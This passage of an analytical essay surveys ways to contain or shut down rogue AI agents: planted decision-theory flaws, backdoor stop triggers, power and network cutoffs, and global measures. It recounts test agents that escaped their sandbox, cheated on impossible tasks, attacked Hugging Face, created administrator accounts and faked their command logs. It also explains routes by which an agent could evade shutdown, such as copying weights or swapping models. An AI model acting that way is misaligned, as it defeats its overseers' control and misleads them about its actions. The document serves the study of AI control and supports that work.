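Even a well-planted flaw has no effect until someone sets up the right situation. The money pump works only if the agent believes in the predictor and the predictor does better than chance. Developers who had kept a copy of an escaped agent could run it to predict the original, but the two might soon differ, and the original might start to choose at random.

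Staging the Sleeping Beauty bets honestly would mean repeatedly starting the agent and shutting it down, erasing its memory each time. Anyone who can do that already controls the agent and doesn't need to win bets against it. People could instead lie to the agent about its awakenings, but Casper warns that this might fail, or that reasoning from a falsehood might lead the agent to unpredictable conclusions.

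### What a bad bet would achieve

A system that loses money keeps running, but Casper thinks bad bets could still help contain an agent if it lost something it needs, such as the resources it uses to pursue its goals. He raises two objections to this idea.

The agent has to respect the rules of the game. Nothing in decision theory stops a powerful agent from ignoring the predictor and taking the $1,000,000. Developers could reward it for following such rules, and Casper thinks this would be easier than giving it good goals in general, though still difficult. But if developers could rely on a hostile system to follow rules, a rule to shut down when asked would be more useful than a rule about boxes.

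His other objection is that people could get the same behaviour with a bribe. If the agent will give up computing power for a reward it wrongly expects, it will presumably do the same for a real one. This objection seems less serious, because a bribe uses up something of value, while the money pump earns its operator a dollar a round. People with nothing the agent wanted could not bribe it, though they would also have trouble staging a convincing bet.

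Some of the other flaws come closer to stopping an agent. Suppose an agent owns a store of value that doubles at every step as long as it pays a small fixed fee, and it can cash in the store at any time. If it treats the future as endless, waiting always looks better than cashing in, so it pays the fee forever and never collects. This happens even if it discounts the future by 10 per cent a step, because a doubled store would still look 1.8 times as good. To use this flaw, people would have to offer something that appeared to double without limit. Even then, the agent could do other things while it waited.

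A stranger flaw would let people choose an agent's action. Imagine an agent that always does whatever it can prove it will do, and that knows this about itself. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, states that a system that can prove "if X is provable, then X is true" can also prove X. Let X be "I will take the $5 and leave the $10". The agent knows it does what it proves, so it can prove that if X is provable, then X is true. It can therefore prove X, and it takes the $5. The same argument works for any other action. Casper sees some potential for using this flaw to contain an agent, but doubts that the flaw would be stable. It also requires an agent that chooses by proving theorems about itself, and language models work very differently.

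### Why an agent would remove the flaw

A flaw that costs an agent money gives it a reason to fix the flaw. Casper points out that a causal decision theorist who knew that Newcomb's game was coming would rewrite its own code to take one box, for the purely causal reason that the change would affect what the predictor put in the boxes. Once the prediction is made, the agent sees nothing to gain from the rewrite. Anyone who planted this flaw would therefore have to exploit it by surprise, which would probably work only once.

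An agent could also lose the flaw without rewriting itself. If it builds a successor or delegates work to a new system, the new system may not have the flaw, especially if the flaw came from an unusual training procedure. Knowledge of decision theory could also help an agent overcome the flaw, and Casper notes that his own paper could have this effect. Language models learn from published text, so anyone who plants a flaw should assume that a capable model has learned about it. Casper concludes that any of the nine flaws could be unstable.

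Some agents would be slower to repair themselves. A model that can't change its weights can't remove a flaw in them, although it might learn to recognise the situation and refuse to take part. The more serious problem for Durability is that the abilities that make a system dangerous, such as planning ahead and reasoning about itself, would also help it notice the flaw, so a planted flaw of this sort would tend to last longest in systems people have less reason to fear.

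A planted flaw that shows only in rare situations won't annoy customers, but everyday use won't reveal whether it is still there. To check, the people who planted it have to recreate those situations, and each test gives the agent a chance to learn about the flaw.

### Belief in a simulation

Casper also proposes planting in an agent the belief that it may be living in a simulation run by people who will switch it off if it misbehaves. The agent would then have a reason to behave, much as if it faced an off switch it could not disable. This would not require anyone to stage a bet or send a secret message.

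An early human-level AI might arrive at this belief by itself. If it thought developers always simulate such systems before building them, or would simulate many of them later, it should conclude that most systems like it exist in simulations. Developers could encourage this conclusion by telling it about earlier systems they had simulated, or by explaining why they would want to simulate systems like it.

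The restraint works only for some goals. Citing an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Casper distinguishes goals that an agent can nearly satisfy from goals that it can always pursue further. Suppose an agent is 99 per cent sure that it is in a simulation. Cooperating has an expected value of 1. Rebelling gets it nothing in a simulation, but in the real world it can take over the planet's factories and make a million times as many paperclips.

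An agent that values every paperclip equally gives rebellion an expected value of 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000, so it rebels despite its doubts. If the total value of paperclips levels off and can never exceed 2, rebellion is worth at most 0.01 × 2 = 0.02, and the agent cooperates. Developers would therefore have to get the agent's goals partly right before the belief could restrain it.

Casper expects the belief to weaken over time if no simulators ever seem to intervene. Suppose that the agent starts out 90 per cent sure that it is in a simulation, and thinks that simulators would visibly intervene in one month out of ten. Each quiet month multiplies the odds of a simulation by 0.9:

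odds after n quiet months = 9 × 0.9ⁿ

After 21 months the odds are about even, and after 43 the agent is about 91 per cent sure that its world is real. Its confidence would grow more slowly if it thought that simulators intervene only against misbehaviour, because a well-behaved agent would then expect no intervention whether its world was real or simulated. But it might misbehave in small ways to test whether anyone intervenes.

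The belief would weaken faster if the agent suspected that its makers had planted the idea to control it. The agent would then give less weight to their evidence, and Casper expects it to change its behaviour accordingly. Outsiders could also exploit the belief. A criminal who persuaded the agent that he spoke for the simulators would gain some of the influence the developers wanted for themselves.

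### Artificial stupidity

Developers could also keep a system's abilities limited at all times. In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) propose restricting a general AI's computing power and memory, or making it worse at certain tasks. They extend to safety a term that journalists use for the deliberate mistakes that help a program pass as human. They survey the limits of human intellect to decide which ones a machine should share, and think it may need some human biases as well. *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (2020) quotes the goal of an AI that has general intelligence but is no more capable than an average person.

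A limit like this gives people nothing to trigger. If it works, it does so by keeping the system weak enough for other measures to stop it. It might also help a planted flaw last, since a weaker system is less likely to find it.

The proposed limits would not be subtle, because customers would notice them every day. A company that held its system to the level of an average person would lose business to companies that did not, and today's leading models can already solve open problems in mathematics. Whether the limit lasts depends on where it is. A cap on memory or computing power disappears if the agent copies itself to a larger machine. A weakness in the weights would be copied along with the agent, but someone could remove it through training. Even if a system only matched human ability on each task, we would still know little about what thousands of copies could do together.

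### Hidden triggers

A *backdoor* is a hidden rule that makes a model behave in a chosen way when its input contains a secret trigger. Of all planted weaknesses, it has the strongest theory behind it. Researchers usually study backdoors as a threat. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model passes all the bank's tests, but the company can make it approve any application by changing a few digits. A developer who wanted leverage over its own system could similarly plant a backdoor with a trigger that makes the system stop.

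One way to plant a weakness in a finished model is to add a check for a *digital signature*, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. If part of an input is a valid signature for the rest, the check overrides the model's answer. Another way is to change only the random numbers that the training procedure draws. The planter picks numbers that look random but contain a secret pattern, and adding this pattern to any input flips the model's answer.

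| | Signature check | Altered random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| What the planter must control | The finished model | The randomness used in training |
| What the proof assumes | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) | Certain problems about lattices, or about hidden patterns in networks, are hard |
| Whether someone with the weights can tell that it is there | Possibly, as nothing hides the check | No |
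| Whether someone who has seen a trigger can make new ones | No | Yes, after seeing one |

These assumptions are respectable, since much of modern cryptography depends on them or on similar ones. They also give backdoors an advantage over the decision-theory flaws. A very intelligent system might reason its way out of a bad bet, but it could not forge a signature without breaking the cryptography or stealing the key. Gruetzemacher's proposal to rely on limits that no intelligence can overcome has the same appeal.

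Someone planting a backdoor to gain leverage over a rogue AI would want one that the AI can't detect and that nobody can copy. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether one backdoor can have both properties. Their proofs concern models that sort inputs into two classes, and the proofs about altered random numbers cover only simple networks with one hidden layer. They do not show how to stop an agent that plans over many steps.

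An agent could disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence that adds random noise to each input and averages the results, so that a small trigger no longer changes the answer. The defender has to know roughly how large the trigger might be, and too much noise makes the model less accurate. Further training is less reliable, because Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to build a network that the standard training method leaves unchanged. But an agent with enough computing power could train a new model to imitate the old one on ordinary inputs, so the new model would not learn to respond to the trigger.

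### An experiment on planted triggers

Developers of language models would find it easiest to plant a trigger through training examples, as most attackers in the research literature do. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a trigger planted only through the labels on training examples can't have the protection of a digital signature. If the examples are enough to teach the model which inputs are triggers, someone else with the same number of examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the model won't learn it either.

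His experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agree with the proof. He trained the models to print a fixed insult whenever the input met a secret condition. When the condition depended on a single position in the input, the planter's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When it depended on a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance. In all the settings tested, the defender could recover any trigger that worked for the planter.

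This is the most direct experimental evidence here on planted weaknesses, though it concerns triggers rather than decision-theory flaws. It supports Implantability, because ordinary training planted working triggers in language models. It is less encouraging about Stability, but the proof assumes that the defender has labelled examples of triggers. Kaneko says that access to a model's weights does not by itself provide these examples. An escaped agent would have none if its developers had never used the trigger. Existing tools that infer triggers from a model's behaviour could supply some. In Kaneko's tests, these tools were good enough for moderately complex rules, though the defender then needed more examples.

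A planted stop trigger is therefore most secure before anyone uses it. If people pull it once and the agent keeps running elsewhere, as another copy or with a record of what happened, that use may have revealed how the trigger works. One use is enough to reveal a trigger that relies on altered random numbers. If the trigger relies on a signature check instead, the agent still couldn't produce new triggers, but it would know which input had stopped it and could look for the check.

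### Who else could pull the lever

Anyone who learns of a planted flaw in decision-making can exploit it, not just the developer. For example, if a company's trading agents are plain causal decision theorists, a stranger who finds out can run the money pump on them. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that the profit gives people a strong incentive to set up such situations. The developer could not safely tell customers about the flaw, and would knowingly be selling them a product that strangers could use to take their money.

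If a planted weakness requires a signature, only someone with the secret key can use it, so the risk depends on the people who keep the key. Customers would have to trust them not to stop a hospital's system by mistake or under pressure from a government. If only one person could use the key, it might be unavailable in an emergency, but each additional keyholder is another person a thief could bribe. If the same key worked on every copy of a model, anyone who stole it could stop them all. A rogue agent that knew about the key would have a reason to target the keyholders before they used it.

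## Cutting power, computing and network access at a known site

An AI system's *infrastructure dependence* is its need for working hardware, electricity and network connections. People can exploit this need without understanding the system. Switching off the computer works on any system, however well it reasons, whereas a planted trigger or hidden instruction does nothing unless the system reads it.

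Shutting down the computers at one site stops an AI system only if the system depends on that site. Every system needs suitable hardware somewhere, but one with a copy elsewhere can carry on wherever it finds that hardware. Arguments about shutting down AI systems often confuse dependence on a particular site with the general need for hardware.

Once people know the site and can reach the machines, cutting power, computing or network access is close to certain to work. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, told USA Today that stopping AI in a single building could be "trivially easy" and might mean literally pulling a plug. Finding out which building to shut down, and getting somebody to do it before a copy is running elsewhere, are harder.

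### Why running a model takes so little hardware

Running a model on a single task takes far less computation than training it, mostly because the task involves far less text. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, and running takes about two.

Take an imaginary model with 100 billion (10¹¹) weights, which its developer trained on 10 trillion (10¹³) tokens:

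training = 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations

one answer of 1,000 tokens = 2 × 10¹¹ × 10³ = 2 × 10¹⁴ operations

Training took as much computation as producing 30 billion answers. It had to finish within months, so the developer needed thousands of chips working together. Running one copy mainly requires enough memory to hold the weights. At two bytes per weight, this model takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a few data-centre chips. Leading developers rarely publish the sizes of their models, and some are probably much larger. But even a model ten times this size would need a tiny fraction of its training hardware to run.

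Many organisations can therefore run models that they could not have trained. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2, another developer's model with published weights, on its own hardware when it investigated the attack on its systems in July 2026.

If an escaped agent has copies at several sites, people have to find and stop all of them. Suppose it has 20 copies, and the authorities have a 95 per cent chance of shutting down each one in time. Their chance of stopping all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. This treats the sites as independent, which they might not be. Seizing one copy could reveal where the others are, or warn them to move.

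A partial shutdown could still be useful. An agent that relies on hundreds of copies working together to do damage needs far more hardware than a single copy does, and large installations are easier to find. Closing its main site might leave a few copies running elsewhere that can do much less damage.

### A ladder of six responses

Colgan and colleagues place cutting the power last in a sequence of six responses because it is a blunt way to stop an agent. The later responses are less precise and more disruptive, and people use them when the earlier ones have failed.

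| Step | Who acts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitor the system | The developer, or the firm using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily and revoke its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | It has accounts or passwords that no person knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on hardware outside the developer's control |
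| 4. Shut down the building's computers | The data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Force others to disconnect it from the network | Companies that carry or exchange internet traffic, and the operator of a shared site | Somebody misses a connection, or the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Cut the site off from the grid | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers abroad |

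In the earlier scenario of a commercial hacking agent, the first three steps have already failed, so the data-centre operator is the next party able to act. But the agent creates its extra credentials under the firm's verified billing relationship, so the operator may see only a paying customer.

Colgan and colleagues chose a moderately dangerous agent because the law matters most in less extreme cases. In an emergency that threatened civilisation, officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. *Who is responsible for shutting down rogue AI*, an online post, suggests that people may face a less extreme case if AI abilities keep developing unevenly, since a rogue system could then be dangerous but still have exploitable weaknesses.

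The same post also presents the opposite view as theoretically compelling. On that view, if AI abilities increased very fast, the first rogue system able to threaten humanity would probably leave no chance for serious opposition. *Can't we just unplug it?* raises similar doubts about the case of sudden gains in ability, and suggests that faster ways to shut down servers and data centres "may be a minor palliative".

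In the moderate case, the earlier steps could fail because the developer is unwilling or unable to act, because the agent has turned the company's monitoring and credentials against it, or because people don't agree in time that they have lost control. Colgan and colleagues add that an agent might compromise the computers that would carry a shutdown order. A hand-operated switch is safer from this, though the agent could still try to deceive the person operating it.

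### Backup power

Data centres are built to keep customers' programs running when the grid fails, and they will respond the same way when somebody cuts the supply on purpose. Many monitor the grid for disturbances and switch to backup power automatically.

In Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, about 40 of them switched to backup power simultaneously in February 2025 after a high-voltage line malfunctioned, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in alchristie's *The Tail Wagging the Dog*. They had been using enough electricity for more than a million homes. About 70 had disconnected from the grid in July 2024, when another line failed.

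These incidents were unintended, but they are a reasonable guide to what would happen if somebody shut data centres down deliberately. They also show a risk to other grid users. Supply has to match demand, so PJM, the regional grid operator, had to reduce generation quickly each time. A PJM executive said that the losses, which were below 2,000 megawatts, caused concern but no emergency, but he was worried about a loss of 3,000 or 5,000. By August 2026, Owens (2026), in *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds*, was calling for new rules after Virginia had lost more than 3,000 megawatts of data-centre demand. Grid operators should be able to manage the disconnection of one site to stop an agent, but perhaps not of dozens of large sites at once.

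American authorities have come to rely on data centres' ability to run without the grid. *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* (Hale, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to use their backup generators so that residents could have more power for air conditioning. As data centres get better at running on their own power, disconnecting them from the grid will achieve less.

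Some sites also have their own main power supply. *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit* (DiGangi, 2026) describes an xAI data centre powered by a gas plant, which the Defense Department called critical to national security. The Justice Department took the company's side in a lawsuit over the turbines. Officials who wanted to shut down such a site would first have to overcome opposition within their own government.

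On-site power is not always dependable. AI data centres can change their power use abruptly, and Malik reports in *AI data centres' volatile power demand strains equipment, threatens grids* that this has cracked turbines and broken the cranks of small gas engines. The strain is greatest during training, when all the processors speed up and slow down together. A rogue agent that was running but not training might put less stress on the generators. Even if the generators eventually failed, people trying to stop the agent could not count on this happening by a particular date.

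Backup generators are mostly not a problem if the operator cooperates, because staff can switch off the agent's servers directly. But people would cut grid power only after the operator had failed to act, and the generators would then run for as long as somebody kept supplying them with fuel.

### Who can order a shutdown, and who would want to

According to Colgan and colleagues, neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut an escaped system's power fast enough today. If the companies involved refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court. A court order could make an unwilling operator shut down the building, including its backup generators, but getting the order takes time. Forcing the site off the network could be even harder, because officials would have to reach every private company that connects it to the outside world.

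Colgan and colleagues identify five ways a shutdown order could fail, including difficulty physically locating the agent, backup power, and uncertainty about the law and which institution should act. They criticise current policy proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. Their analysis covers only the United States, and an American court order may have no effect on a copy running in another country.

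A company that could act immediately may not want to. Vermeer told USA Today that shutting off a data centre stops everything in it, so the company risks angry customers and legal claims. Suppose a shutdown would cost a company $10 million, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the alarm is real. A real escape would do $1 billion of damage, of which the company would have to pay a tenth:

expected cost to the company of waiting = 0.05 × $100 million = $5 million

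expected cost to everyone of waiting = 0.05 × $1 billion = $50 million

The company saves money by waiting, although waiting is much worse overall. If it had to pay for all the damage, it would have a strong reason to shut down. Vermeer makes the same point about liability, but he also thinks an operator can act faster than a government official and is more likely to know whether a shutdown is necessary.

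If Anyone Builds It is more pessimistic about companies. It argues that when AI developers saw their models planning to steal their own weights, they found reasons to dismiss each incident, such as the model being too incompetent to succeed or the test being contrived. The website was written to persuade readers that superintelligence is extremely dangerous, so its account may not give the companies the benefit of the doubt. Each dismissal may have been correct, but a company that has dismissed many warnings could easily dismiss a serious one too.

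### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI could legally stop the models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without anyone's permission, because it had trained them and was running them in its own test environment. But the company took nine days from the start of the main attack to work out that its own agents were probably responsible.

The agents were taking part in ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. They were supposed to work in sandboxes, isolated from one another and from the internet. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, so they looked for ways to cheat. Some discovered they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages.

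METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700 of them joined the attack, mostly, it seems, to find out how the test was scored. METR relied heavily on AI tools to go through the records and warns that these tools made mistakes.

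OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 provides most of the dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reports suspicious activity, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the software store offline and revokes the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | Testing resumes |
| 8 July | Agents get onto the internet by another route |
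| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack |

The problem began with monitoring, the lowest level of intervention. In June, responders traced the suspicious activity to the test and saw that agents were using the software store as a message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs. When OpenAI revoked credentials in July, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet understand how much the agents were communicating. A day after testing resumed, agents had a new message board and a new way onto the internet.

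According to OpenAI, they then went from running code on a single Hugging Face machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. The intrusion also took place over a weekend. A court would have been very unlikely to hear both sides and issue an order in that time, even if somebody had known whom to name in it.

### What stopped the agents

The attack was fading before anyone at OpenAI knew about it. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at once, including those coordinating the attack. METR thinks some outside process probably ended their runs unexpectedly, but did not confirm this. The stoppage doesn't seem to have been a response to the attack.

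Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out of its systems on 13 July. It also contacted Modal, a cloud company, to have the agents removed from a customer's environment that they had been using as a base. Some of the agents noticed that their credentials had stopped working. One guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. This was a success for the second step on the ladder, and it was achieved by the victim, which could cut off access to its own systems without knowing who the intruders were.

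Hugging Face could not have shut down the models, because it didn't know whose they were. In its 16 July disclosure, Hugging Face said the attacker might have been using a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted one with published weights. Commercial models also made the investigation harder by refusing to process the attack commands, so Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events.

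OpenAI had the opposite problem. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already done so. Two of the credentials matched ones that Hugging Face had found in the attacker's possession, and OpenAI's systems appeared in Hugging Face's records of the attack.

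Shortly after examining the alert of 19 July, OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs, then blocked the test entirely and restricted network access, all without having to cut power. This supports Effect for today's agents on known servers. Access failed for more than a week, though, because the company that could stop the runs and the company that had the evidence did not know they were dealing with the same incident. An agent trying to avoid shutdown would have a strong reason to keep them from finding out.

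Axios reports that OpenAI now aims for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". This could remove the delay between an alarm and a decision, but a person or program would still have to recognise the issue as severe. In June, the on-call staff received the alert and judged that the test could continue.

### What a shutdown can leave behind

OpenAI needed several more days to be sure it had stopped everything. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the attack. On 29 July, they found and shut down another saved version of a model from the same family. OpenAI was searching its own computers, with full access and strong reasons to be thorough. Searching for copies on stolen machines would be much harder.

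Agents can also leave behind material that helps other agents. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found secret keys and code from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access to the software store. Switching off the agents that first obtained those keys would not have prevented this. According to OpenAI, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and disabled 311 collections of files in the store that agents had used for messages. The company also rebuilt the compromised systems.

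The records that investigators rely on may also be unreliable. METR estimates that in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, an agent made it look as if it had run a different command from the one it actually ran. The examples it found were small trials and easy to spot. The agents were trying to fool an examiner who they wrongly believed would check how they had solved their tasks. But the same skill would be just as useful for hiding from a security team, and it makes the false logs in the Brown University scenario more plausible.

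### Whether an agent could restart elsewhere

The agents in the July attack reached many outside computers, but the models themselves stayed on OpenAI's computers. To survive a shutdown there, an agent would have to get its weights out, find hardware that can run them and set itself up without its operators noticing.

The UK AI Security Institute has tested models on individual skills they would need to replicate themselves. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the success rate on these tests rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. The Institute cautions that the tests are controlled and don't show that a model could replicate itself in real conditions.

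An agent's success at separate skills overstates what it can do from start to finish. If an escape took five steps, and an agent had a 60 per cent chance at each, it would complete all five in about 8 per cent of attempts (0.6⁵). But if 30 agents tried independently, there would be about a 91 per cent chance that at least one succeeded. Their attempts probably wouldn't be independent, since copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. However, the agents in July shared what they learned, so one agent's discovery helped hundreds of others.

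The July attack is some evidence from outside a controlled test. Without anyone at OpenAI intending it, the agents found working credentials, got onto the internet and ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines. Getting a large model out would be a different sort of task because of its size. OpenAI reports that an agent downloaded a private 731-megabyte file, and the hypothetical model described earlier would be more than 270 times bigger.

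Size alone gives little protection on a fast connection. At one gigabit per second, the 200 gigabytes would take about 27 minutes to copy, far less than the nine days OpenAI needed to connect its agents with the attack. If the company limited outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, the copy would take more than 18 days. This would give the people watching more time, but only on connections they knew about and controlled.

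Colgan and colleagues accept that some agents already seem able to move quickly to almost any device. Shutting down a known site is therefore most useful against an agent that is large, slow to move or unaware that a shutdown is coming. A more capable agent can end its dependence on the site in advance, and the improving test results suggest that people should not expect this weakness to last.

### Changing the model behind an agent

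An agent might survive a shutdown without copying any weights if its harness, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions, can use a different model. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that a harness cut off from OpenAI's model could switch to one from Anthropic, Google or xAI, or to a Chinese model.

A harness is also much easier to move than a model. Nguyen puts its size at 20 to 30 lines of code, though many useful agents have much longer ones. The harness can run on an ordinary computer almost anywhere, while the model does the heavy computing in somebody else's data centre. He concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee that an agent stopped.

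The technical part of this objection is well supported. PentestGPT, the attacking agent in the AgentSnare test, ran on models from four different developers. But each new model needs an account or hardware, and a commercial provider can refuse harmful requests, look for suspicious patterns or close the account. If several companies knew about the agent, they could all try to block it, which might leave it with only the models it could run itself.

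Nguyen goes further and says that a model without a harness can't be rogue, because it has no personality of its own. The July attack doesn't fit this well. METR estimates that about 95 per cent of the attacking agents ran on an experimental OpenAI model that the company had trained to be highly persistent, and about 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also says that the experimental model drove most of the attack. These shares partly depend on how many agents of each kind OpenAI had started, so they don't give a clean comparison of the two models. Still, the model seems to have made a difference, and a replacement might be less persistent or refuse to take part.

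The objection is strongest when an agent's harness instructs it to do harm and several models would follow those instructions. Shutting down one company's model would then interrupt the agent only briefly. If the harmful goal is instead in the model's weights, swapping in a different model may end the problem, so the agent would have a reason to avoid the swap.

People can also stop an agent from doing damage without finding its harness or its model. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jason Rebholz, who runs the security company Evoke, recommends that companies control their own agents and keep outside agents from abusing their systems. Another specialist in the article suggests credentials that expire after a set time, which would end an agent's access even if nobody had noticed anything wrong.

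When an agent's access has an expiry time, people don't have to detect the agent before they can stop it. This works only if the agent can't renew its own access. Some of OpenAI's agents had obtained a key that let them issue themselves new administrator credentials at any time, so an expiry time would not have stopped them.

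## When people depend on the same infrastructure

Shutting down one data centre mostly harms the customers whose programs run there. If a rogue AI had copies in many countries, stopping it might require cutting electricity or communications across whole regions, and hospitals, water companies and food suppliers depend on them too. Whether people would gain from this depends on whether they or the AI would lose more, and for how long.

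Suppose a power cut halves what both an AI system and people can do. The system recovers in a week because its copies restart wherever the power comes back first, while people need 26 weeks to repair the damage. The system loses half a week's worth of activity and people lose 13 weeks' worth. The cut constrains the system, so it meets the premise of Effect, but it fails on Net benefit.

Interruptions also do less harm to software than to people. A saved model is unchanged after a month without electricity, but many patients would not survive that long without working hospitals. A brief shutdown could still be worthwhile if people used the time to find and delete copies, or if it interrupted an attack that depended on speed.

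### Nuclear explosions in space

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three extreme responses to a rogue AI that has spread worldwide, or soon will, and threatens imminent catastrophe. Vermeer chose technical measures with potential global reach that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice.

The most destructive option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space. Each explosion would send an electromagnetic pulse towards the ground and induce high voltages in wires and circuits. The pulse peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre, which produces 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna. That can be enough to ruin small components connected to it.

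Buildings weaken the pulse. Windowless metal walls cut it to a tenth, so the same antenna indoors would get about 50 volts. Many devices also have some protection against static electricity. Longer wires pick up more energy, so the power grid is more exposed than a computer inside a data centre. The pulse could therefore leave much of a rogue AI's hardware working while cutting off the electricity that people need. Losing the grid might stop the hardware too, but data centres usually have backup generators and most homes don't.

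Coverage is another problem. An explosion less than 100 kilometres up can affect more than a million square kilometres, but the pulse exceeds three quarters of its peak strength over only about 100,000 of them. Vermeer works out how many explosions it would take to cover a tenth of the world's 150 million square kilometres of land at that strength:

area to cover = 0.1 × 150 million km² = 15 million km²

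explosions needed = 15 million ÷ 100,000 = 150

He presents this as an extreme example. The number would be smaller if a weaker pulse were enough or if people knew exactly which data centres to hit. It could also be larger, because the calculation assumes that the affected areas fit together without gaps or overlaps. The explosions would have to be spaced out, because the atmosphere needs time to recover between them. Nobody knows how long that takes, and a system that survived the first explosions could use the time to prepare for the rest.

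For the plan to work, the pulse would have to disable enough equipment in real conditions, and Vermeer thinks nobody can know whether it would without trying it. The United States would need enough suitable weapons and ways to deliver them. The pulse would also have to weaken the AI's ability to threaten people more than it weakened people's ability to fight back, which it might not do if the AI had shielded robots or could restore itself from backups. Other nuclear powers would have to hold their fire while watching what looked exactly like a pre-emptive nuclear strike. Vermeer doubts that all these conditions could be met at once. He thinks that if people knew where the AI was running, they would probably do better to cut the power to that cluster or region.

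### Shutting down the internet

The purpose of a global internet shutdown would be to stop the AI from making more copies of itself and coordinating the ones it has. The internet has few central points that someone could switch off, and each of the three methods that Vermeer examines has a gap.

| Method | What the United States would need to control | How a rogue AI might get around it |
|---|---|---|
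| The largest networks stop announcing which addresses they can reach | Nearly all of those networks, most of them probably based abroad | Set up routes through smaller or private networks |
| The root servers, which help to turn website names into numerical addresses, go offline or give false answers | The 12 organisations that run the 13 root servers | Use stored records, or the numerical addresses themselves |
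| People disconnect exchange points, where networks meet, and undersea cables | Sites across the world, including more than 1,500 exchange points | Use satellites, private links and connections within countries |

The attack on website names may be the most feasible, because nine of the 12 organisations have their headquarters in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But many other servers keep copies of the records, so it would take about a day for most lookups to fail. People use names because they are easier than long numbers. A rogue AI could store the numbers instead, so people would probably lose more from this attack than the AI would.

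Vermeer considers it physically impossible to disconnect the whole internet quickly enough to be useful. Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchange points and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. This would hinder an AI that still had to move its weights, which can take weeks over a slow connection. It would hinder copies much less if they were already in place and only needed to exchange short messages.

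None of the three methods would delete any copies. People would have to find and remove the copies some other way, and organise this without the internet. Meanwhile, the shutdown could disrupt banks, traffic control, public safety and the control systems of factories and utilities.

### Sending AI after AI

Specialised AI tools would do less damage to infrastructure. *Digital vermin*, an idea from Vermeer's RAND colleague Edward Geist, would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and run useless calculations, leaving less processing power for the rogue AI. *Hunter/killer AI* would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them.

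The vermin and the hunter/killer AI would both need to be good at breaking into computers and staying there. The vermin would also have to adapt quickly enough to survive the rogue AI's attempts to remove them. The hunter/killer AI would have to defeat the rogue AI while remaining under human control. Vermeer suspects that these requirements may be incompatible, since restrictions that keep a hunter under control might also make it lose. But the hunter could run on whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to rely on computing power stolen from scattered devices.

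Ideally, the vermin would have a kill switch so that people could get rid of them after the crisis. Vermeer warns that the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first, which is the usual problem with a planted weakness. Until someone removed the vermin, they would also take processing power from the owners of every computer they occupied.

Vermeer suggests combining the options, for example by releasing hunters first, then restricting the internet to stop the remaining copies from spreading, and keeping the nuclear option as a last resort. The order matters because an internet shutdown would also make it harder for the hunters to reach their targets.

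He concludes that existing technical tools may not work against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide, and that the AI tools seem more promising but are highly speculative. He also concludes that planning with partners before a crisis could make better responses available, and that prevention is more important because there will probably be no effective response.

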